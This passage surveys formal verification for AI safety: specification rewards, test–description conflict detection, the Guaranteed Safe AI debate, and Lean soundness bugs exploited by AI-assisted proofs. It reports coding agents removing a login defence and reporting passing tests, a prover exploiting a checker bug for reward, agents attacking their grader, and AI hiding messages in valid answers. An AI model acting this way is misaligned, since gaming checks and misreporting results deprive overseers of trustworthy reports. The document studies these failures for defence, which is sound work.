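Suppose the specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. This specification rejects 3 but allows the other three wrong outputs, 14, 99 and 100. Adding a requirement that the result come from the list rules out 14 and 100. The output 99 is for the empty list, so ruling it out takes a requirement that covers that case.

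During training, SpecRL gives a specification up to 0.5 for passing Dafny's checks and up to 0.5 more for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Without a further rule, `ensures true`, which accepts any output, would get 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but didn't verify would get only 0.2. The model could then learn to write empty specifications, so SpecRL gives them zero. It also gives zero if the model changes the program or adds assumptions.

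Both halves of the reward are necessary. When Huang and colleagues trained a small model without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer of the specifications verified than before training. An extreme example is `ensures false`, which rejects every output, right or wrong.

In one case, a program searched a list for an item with a given name. The specification that came with it required only that a matching item exist whenever the program answered "yes". A program that always answers "no" satisfies this, and the specification rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The trained model's specification also required a "yes" whenever a match existed, and it rejected all 8.

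Most results were much weaker. On long programs, the best SpecRL model rejected 24% of the wrong outputs on average with a single attempt, up from 18% before this training. GPT-5.1 rejected 20%. The tests also treat the program's own output as correct, so if the program has a bug, they push the model towards a specification that requires the bug.

Mutation tests change the program instead of its output. The tool MutDafny inserts small faults into a program and checks whether verification fails. If a changed sorting routine still verifies, the specification is probably too weak, although the change may not have affected what the routine does. A failure doesn't prove that the specification rules out the fault, because the change may only have broken a loop invariant that the proof needed.

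### Proving that a task contradicts itself

Coding agents often receive a task description and a set of tests. If the two conflict, agents commonly edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers instead of reporting the problem. In one case, the task required an agent to preserve a defence against hijacked login sessions, but a corrupted test would pass only if the defence was removed. The agent removed it and reported that all the tests passed.

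Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for such conflicts before the agent starts work. One language-model agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean program. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then tries to prove that no function *f* can satisfy both:

¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*).

For example, if the description asks for ascending order but a test requires *f* to leave [2, 1] unchanged, then *f* would have to return both [1, 2] and [2, 1] for the same input.

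SpecGuard, run with GPT-5.6 Sol on 349 real coding tasks whose tests had been deliberately corrupted, detected 57.0% of the resulting conflicts, nearly all of them with a Lean proof (51.1% of all conflicts). It wrongly cleared 8.1% and was undecided on 34.9%. A language model acting as a judge wrongly cleared 39.8%. On the original tasks, SpecGuard raised a false alarm in 6.0% of cases and the judge in 2.3%. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of the conflicts.

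The Lean proof applies to the two translations, which may be wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 specifications behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, 2 too weak and 6 spurious. They also traced the causes of 99 wrong verdicts. A faulty connection between the two translations caused 69% of them, and Lean's proof checking caused none.

SpecGuard also finds naturally occurring conflicts, but at a lower rate. Of 22 from recent software projects, it found 9, cleared 1 and was undecided on 12.

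The method can't detect a missing requirement if both the description and the tests omit it. For example, if neither requires a sorted list to keep its original elements, there is no contradiction to prove. The method also doesn't cover side effects, concurrent programs, or whether a program ever finishes.

### Restatement, review and old programs

If two authors write the specification independently, trying to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent can expose an omission that only one of them made. Biyani and Dvijotham had a model write specifications for 187 short programming tasks that already had human-written ones. Lean proved that 180 of the model's specifications (96%) were equivalent to the human ones. Using two copies of the same model to write both versions is a weaker safeguard, because they may overlook the same thing.

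Reviewers can compare a specification with its purpose, but this is slow. Tan cites a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean, in which a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate result. Language models can help by pointing reviewers to suspicious cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for mismatches between problems and their Lean versions. It found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its reports were correct, so people still had to sort the real faults from the false alarms.

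Using an old program as the specification avoids much of this work. Proving that a new sorting routine always returns the same output as the old one rules out every wrong list in the table above and fixes the order of the two Smiths. But the new routine keeps the old one's bugs, and matching outputs don't prevent the password leak.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Someone can eventually write down everything that matters about the result of a sorting routine. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to provide comparable guarantees for powerful AI systems acting in the world. A verifier would either prove that the effects a world model predicts meet a safety specification or put an upper limit on the probability that they don't. They want society to decide collectively which risks to accept.

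They argue that testing can't give enough confidence, because an AI system may meet situations or attackers that no test anticipated. They compare today's AI to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. That rate fell below 0.4% once engineers understood the theory better.

The proposal covers a range of possible world models:

| Level | World model |
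|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked |
| 4 | models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Specifications fall on a similar scale, from people's intuitive judgements to a complete description of everything humans might want. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, are in between.

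*Provably safe systems*, an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), explains that a powerful AI can search for the proof without people having to understand the AI itself. People need to understand only the specification and a proof checker of perhaps a few hundred lines. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to specify, particularly in computer security.

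### Objections about the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that the software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

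Living things are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to prove that their products are safe. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

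In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that Guaranteed Safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that neural networks are far too large for verification tools. The size of the network matters less for Guaranteed Safe AI, which can check a system's outputs without analysing the network that produced them.

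Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it can't be done yet.

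This would be much easier than simulating a body, but it narrows the specification. A DNA sequence that can't enter human cells might still code for a poison or for a virus that destroys crops. A comment on Dickson's article mentions the even narrower goal of DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. That rule is much easier to state, but it leaves out any pathogen not on the list.

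Critics also doubt that cautious models can be useful. A commenter on Ammann's article asks how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. But as with the door that might jam, if the set is too large, no useful action can be proved safe. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits power grids, supply chains and software better.

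Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict their effects, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They may be right, but people might still be unable to check those models, because the AI's predictions might exist only inside a neural network that nobody understands.

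The proposal also allows for errors in the model, but these add up over time, like the failures in a robot's long plan. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee has at least a 99% chance of holding in the real world over 10 steps, but this minimum falls to 37% over 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests guarantees over short periods, with a backup controller ready to take over, as in the Black-Box Simplex design. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens. A critic commenting on Ammann's article objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. For example, it could detect that a van's brakes are weaker than expected, though perhaps too late.

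A very capable AI could also hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. When many answers are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry a message or a hidden effect. Ammann's remedy is to prove that only one answer is acceptable, so that the AI can only give it or decline. The complete specification for sorting numbers allows only one answer. Most specifications for plans and programs don't, because the same task usually has many valid solutions.

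### Progress since 2024

AI has become far better at finding proofs. Ammann noted that the best provers went from solving 26% of miniF2F to 63% in a year. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem goes much further and supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI could find proofs too difficult for people to produce.

Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with modelling and specification, and so far that has been right. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews research on world models and warns that accurate predictions don't show that a model is safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans, and later updates can preserve them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that developers still have to combine learned models with control theory or formal verification to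 get provable guarantees.

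## What the checker itself takes on trust

Some checkers have limits by design, such as Alive2's bound on loops. The kernel of a proof assistant has no such limit, so if it accepts a false theorem, either the kernel or something it depends on is faulty. More and more work depends on these kernels. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company fully formulated its results in the proof assistant Lean.

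That same summer, people and AI systems found a series of bugs that could make Lean accept false theorems. The mathematician Terence Tao called it the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", according to *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which is sceptical of automated proof.

### Seven layers beneath a theorem

Anyone who relies on a Lean theorem also relies on these layers:

| Layer | What it does | How it could let a false theorem through |
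|---|---|---|
| Logic | sets the axioms and rules of proof | the rules allow a contradiction |
| Kernel | checks each proof against the rules | it omits a check |
| Notation | lets people write statements in familiar symbols | a statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean |
| Native evaluation (optional) | runs compiled code and accepts the answer without a proof | the code disagrees with the logic |
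| Compiler | turns the kernel's source code into machine code | the machine code behaves differently |
| Runtime | manages memory and handles very large numbers | it corrupts data while the kernel is working |
| Sandbox | keeps a proof's own code away from the checker | the code escapes and changes the verdict |

The logic is probably the safest layer. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes it as only slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Nobody has found a contradiction in either. But Gödel proved that a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so some trust is unavoidable.

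*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that many theorems about programs can be trusted as long as the logic that proves them is consistent. These theorems have the form "every number *n* passes test *P*", where a computer can finish the test for any given *n*. "This program never breaks its rule" has this form if *P* checks the program's first *n* steps. Fermat's Last Theorem has it too. If the logic proved a false statement of this kind, some number *n* would fail the test. The steps of that test could be turned into a proof, in the same logic, that *n* fails, which would contradict the proof that every number passes. A consistent logic therefore never proves a false statement of this kind. The argument doesn't cover "this program always finishes", because no finite test can show that a program runs forever.

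Notation can mislead a reader even when the kernel works correctly. Lean lets any file define new symbols or change the meaning of old ones. If a file makes "<" mean "less than or equal to", then "3 < 3" has a valid proof.

### From blue ticks to comparator

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It counts AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious until someone has reviewed them. It then describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

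| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | the kernel has accepted this theorem, given everything it imports | a `sorry` in another theorem that the proof uses |
| A list of axioms | the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms | code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| lean4checker | a separate program runs the stored proof through the kernel again | misleading notation, damaged files, code that takes over the computer |
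| comparator | the proof matches a trusted statement and can be run through several kernels | faults in the few parts that remain trusted |

Comparator starts from a challenge file, in which someone trustworthy has written the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. The guide to Lean's *Comparator* sets out what happens next:

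1. The program builds the submitted file in a sandbox. This is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean is building it.
2. It exports the result as plain data. The remaining steps use only this data, so the submitted code no longer has a chance to run.
3. It compares the statement with the one in the challenge file, including every definition behind it. A file that had changed the meaning of "<" would fail here.
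4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, with the `--paranoid` option, through several independently written kernels as well. All of them must accept it.

The user must not have built the submitted file beforehand, since its code could already have altered the challenge.

The user still trusts the logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the challenge file, and assumes that no bug affects every kernel at once. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware. Comparator's guide includes an extra setting to close a known hole in the sandbox until a new version of Linux fixes it. Attacks on this layer are a realistic concern, since *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation attacked the program that graded them before anything else.

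A challenge can also leave too much to the solver. Suppose it asks whether a conjecture is true and lets the solver define the answer, which should be "true" or "false". The solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself, then prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator accepts this, so its guide says a person or another program must always review definitions the solver supplies.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

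The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean on July 25, 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

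*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. When Lean's kernel processed one complicated kind of data type, it dropped some of the type's parts before checking them. Nanoda checked those parts but failed to check a name elsewhere in the proof. Together, these gaps allowed the proof to reach a contradiction, from which any statement follows, so the proof has no bearing on the conjecture.

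On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could also get a proof past comparator. The current version of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof, because its developer had fixed the other bug about a week earlier. Users who rely on a second kernel therefore have to keep both kernels up to date.

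Adding a second kernel protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. If each kernel independently accepted one bad proof in a thousand, only one in a million would pass both. But the kernels are public, so an attacker can look for a bug in each and write one proof that exploits both. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that his proof matched nanoda's recently reported bug, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

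Kernels can also share a bug. Lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same fault as the official one because its developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (August 2026) described another fault in both the official kernel and nanoda, though apparently not in lean4lean.

### Other bugs found with AI

A few days before the false disproof, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different bug in Lean's kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Two of these could let a bad proof pass comparator when it ran only the official kernel.

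OpenAI then used its internal models to test the kernel. The tests showed that the result of one check could depend on which checks the kernel had run earlier. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and chained these results together, although its equality test didn't justify this. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this bug, both of which Nanoda rejects.

Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. An AI-assisted search found seven in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found them in Isabelle.

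These bugs give little reason to doubt older proofs by honest authors. The Collatz bug, for instance, couldn't affect an ordinary Lean file, because Lean's front end (the part that translates source code for the kernel) makes the check that the kernel omitted. Kumar's proof had to bypass the front end and send its definition straight to the kernel. The bugs matter much more for proofs by AI systems that may search for them.

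### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a margin

Lean's kernel normally evaluates an expression by following the logic's rules step by step, which can be slow. Native evaluation compiles the expression, runs it as an ordinary program and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler and on the hand-written fast versions that Lean substitutes for some functions. Lean doesn't require a proof that these versions agree with the functions' logical definitions.

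The security company Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the function, which cuts a piece out of a text, gave an empty result by its logical definition but returned the whole text when compiled, because the compiled version mishandled certain extreme positions. This made it possible to prove in Lean that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and from that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor marked the proof as accepted with its blue ticks.

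Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part, a memory fault, within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

This was not a bug in the kernel. The second check on Lean's ladder exposes the proof by listing a fourth axiom, which shows that the proof used native evaluation. Comparator would reject the proof if the challenge permitted only the three standard axioms.

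According to the Lean Language Reference, a bug in older versions could make the list of axioms omit an axiom that another axiom depended on, so the list might not show that a proof used native evaluation. Until version 4.28, all native evaluation appeared under one general axiom. Newer versions add a separate axiom for each computation, so a reader can see exactly which results nobody has proved.

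### Testing a verified program 105 million times

Lean's runtime affects programs as well as proofs. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of their main theorems states that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs to look for bugs. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent's 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

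It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive because such faults have troubled compression libraries for decades. But it found one in Lean's runtime, in the function that reserves memory for arrays. The function didn't check whether the requested size was too large for its arithmetic, so it could reserve far too little memory and let the program write past the end of the reserved space. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had this fault.

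The agent also made lean-zip crash with a small archive that listed an enormous file size. The code that reads archives didn't compare the stated size with the real one, so it tried to allocate more memory than the computer had. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program. The theorem above doesn't protect against this attack either, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send it anything.

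Researchers had seen the same pattern in the CompCert compiler. Tests published in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

### Faults that reach the kernel from below

The official kernel uses the same runtime as ordinary Lean programs. In August 2026, Lean's developers fixed another memory fault in that runtime, caused by a counter that could overflow on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could have used the fault to make the official kernel accept a false theorem. Nanoda was not affected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

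The same release replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The old version gave wrong results in rare cases. A kernel that relies on GMP could accept a false theorem because of one wrong multiplication, even if its own code had no bugs. Lean's developers also limited the size of the numbers that the kernel handles, which keeps it away from the least-tested cases.

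*The Industrialization of Noise* argues that the chain of trust has no end, and that trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, and the layer that turns a language model's output into Lean code. The kernel, compiler and operating system do belong in the trusted base, but the translation layer doesn't, because the kernel checks whatever proof that layer produces.

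A proof checker depends on its compiler, because a faulty or malicious compiler can add behaviour that doesn't appear in the checker's source code. Checking each proof with kernels written in different languages reduces this risk, since the same compiler fault is unlikely to make all of them accept the same bad proof.

Verifying the compiler would help more. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, and its proofs from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Lean's compiler first translates Lean programs into C, so a verified C compiler could cover the step from C to machine code. The translation from Lean to C would still need a proof.

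Verification can also extend down to the processor's instructions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) does this for xv6, a small operating system that compiles to 8,725 instructions. The proof, written with extensive help from AI agents, is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 240 for each line of the operating system. The guarantee still depends on Rocq's checker being correct and on a formal model of the RISC-V hardware matching real chips. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard model of the processor, which other proofs may also have taken on trust.

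### A prover that learned to use a bug

Lean's `apply?` command searches the library for a theorem that proves the current goal. Before version 4.20, released in June 2025 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.20.0*, 2025), the command could sometimes leave a proof unfinished without triggering the usual warning. The file compiled even though the kernel had never checked a complete proof of the theorem.

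DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, learned to use this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three of its published proofs to the bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. They conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward and recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation.

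Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on PutnamBench, both by sampling whole proofs and with a tree search. They then listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. These are the proofs they had to discard:

| Attempts per problem | Sampling whole proofs | Tree search |
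|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

A search for the word `sorry` had found nothing wrong with these proofs, but their lists of axioms showed that they were incomplete. Bodla and Yang don't claim that tree search caused the higher counts, but it would not be surprising if it did, since their search favors branches whose proofs compile, including those that compile because of the bug.

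The bug was in Lean's front end. A better kernel would not have prevented it, because the kernel can only check the proofs it receives.

### What a verified kernel adds

A verified kernel comes with a proof that it follows the rules of Lean's logic on every input. If the proof covers the whole kernel, it rules out missing checks like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. Lean now includes two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, and the partly verified lean4lean.

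The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL and TeX, on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. These were some of the results in late November 2026:

| Kernel | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | rejected all | accepted all | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | rejected all | accepted 148, no verdict on 2 | 16.0 minutes |
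| con-leche | Lean | rejected 94, no verdict on 3 | accepted 144, no verdict on 6 | 17.0 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | rejected 94, no verdict on 3 | accepted 144, no verdict on 6 | 9.6 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | rejected all | accepted 143, rejected 7 | 40.3 minutes |

None of the five checkers accepted an invalid proof. The verified kernels look slightly worse than the official one in these tests because they sometimes give no verdict, but this affects only completeness, not soundness. The tests also can't measure the main advantage of verification, since a proof of correctness covers mistakes nobody thought to test for.

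*Lean4Lean* reports that verifying lean4lean had already exposed one soundness bug. But lean4lean had also copied the Collatz bug, in the code that handles complicated data types, which nobody had finished verifying.

A simpler program can sometimes do part of this work. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates complicated data types into simpler ones that are easier to check. It rejects both exploits that OpenAI's agent wrote.

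Verified kernels still depend on the layers below them. Con-leche is a Lean program, so a memory fault in Lean's runtime could affect both it and the official kernel. Con-ron is a Rust program and should avoid that risk. A correctness proof in Lean can show that the kernel applies the rules correctly, but by Gödel's theorem it can't show that Lean's logic is consistent without assuming something stronger.

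Lean itself checks the proof that lean4lean is correct, so the argument may also seem circular. But other kernels can check the same proof, and bugs are very unlikely to make all of them accept a false one by accident.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher and a programmer who reviews code for Lean's mathematical library made a public bet of $256, with the winnings going to charity. The researcher wins if all of the following happen within a year:

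- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that attracts serious discussion, for example because it claims an important result.
- The proof passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it.
- It takes them or others at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because the theorem is subtly misstated.

Both expect AI systems to find more bugs in Lean and to use some of them to cheat, but they disagree about how long a false proof could go undetected.

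The researcher argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a program can score the answers. Reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, and a model that learns to get past both a kernel and the systems monitoring it may also be able to fool human experts. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by looking for them or found some when models cheated during training. The researcher also points to computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physical behaviour of memory chips.

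The programmer replies that a false proof has to look normal under many kinds of inspection. Lean lets experts inspect every stage between the source code and the kernel, and exploits tend to fail when examined in an unexpected way. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code. Suspicious code also needs unusual commands that reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported data can't run code, so experts can examine it safely for as long as they like.

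The programmer is more worried about size, because a short exploit is much harder to find in millions of lines of generated code than in a short proof. The Collatz disproof didn't test this, since its reviewers quickly spotted the exploit. A similar trick in a proof as long as the one for Fermat's Last Theorem could take much longer to find, unless another kernel rejected the proof.

A misstated theorem may be the researcher's best chance. No kernel can detect one, and the programmer admits having thought less carefully about this possibility. Experts would probably start by reading the statement, but a modern theorem can depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.

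The worst outcome is that a false proof passes every check and nobody finds the flaw before the year ends. The bet can't measure this outcome, because the programmer would win.
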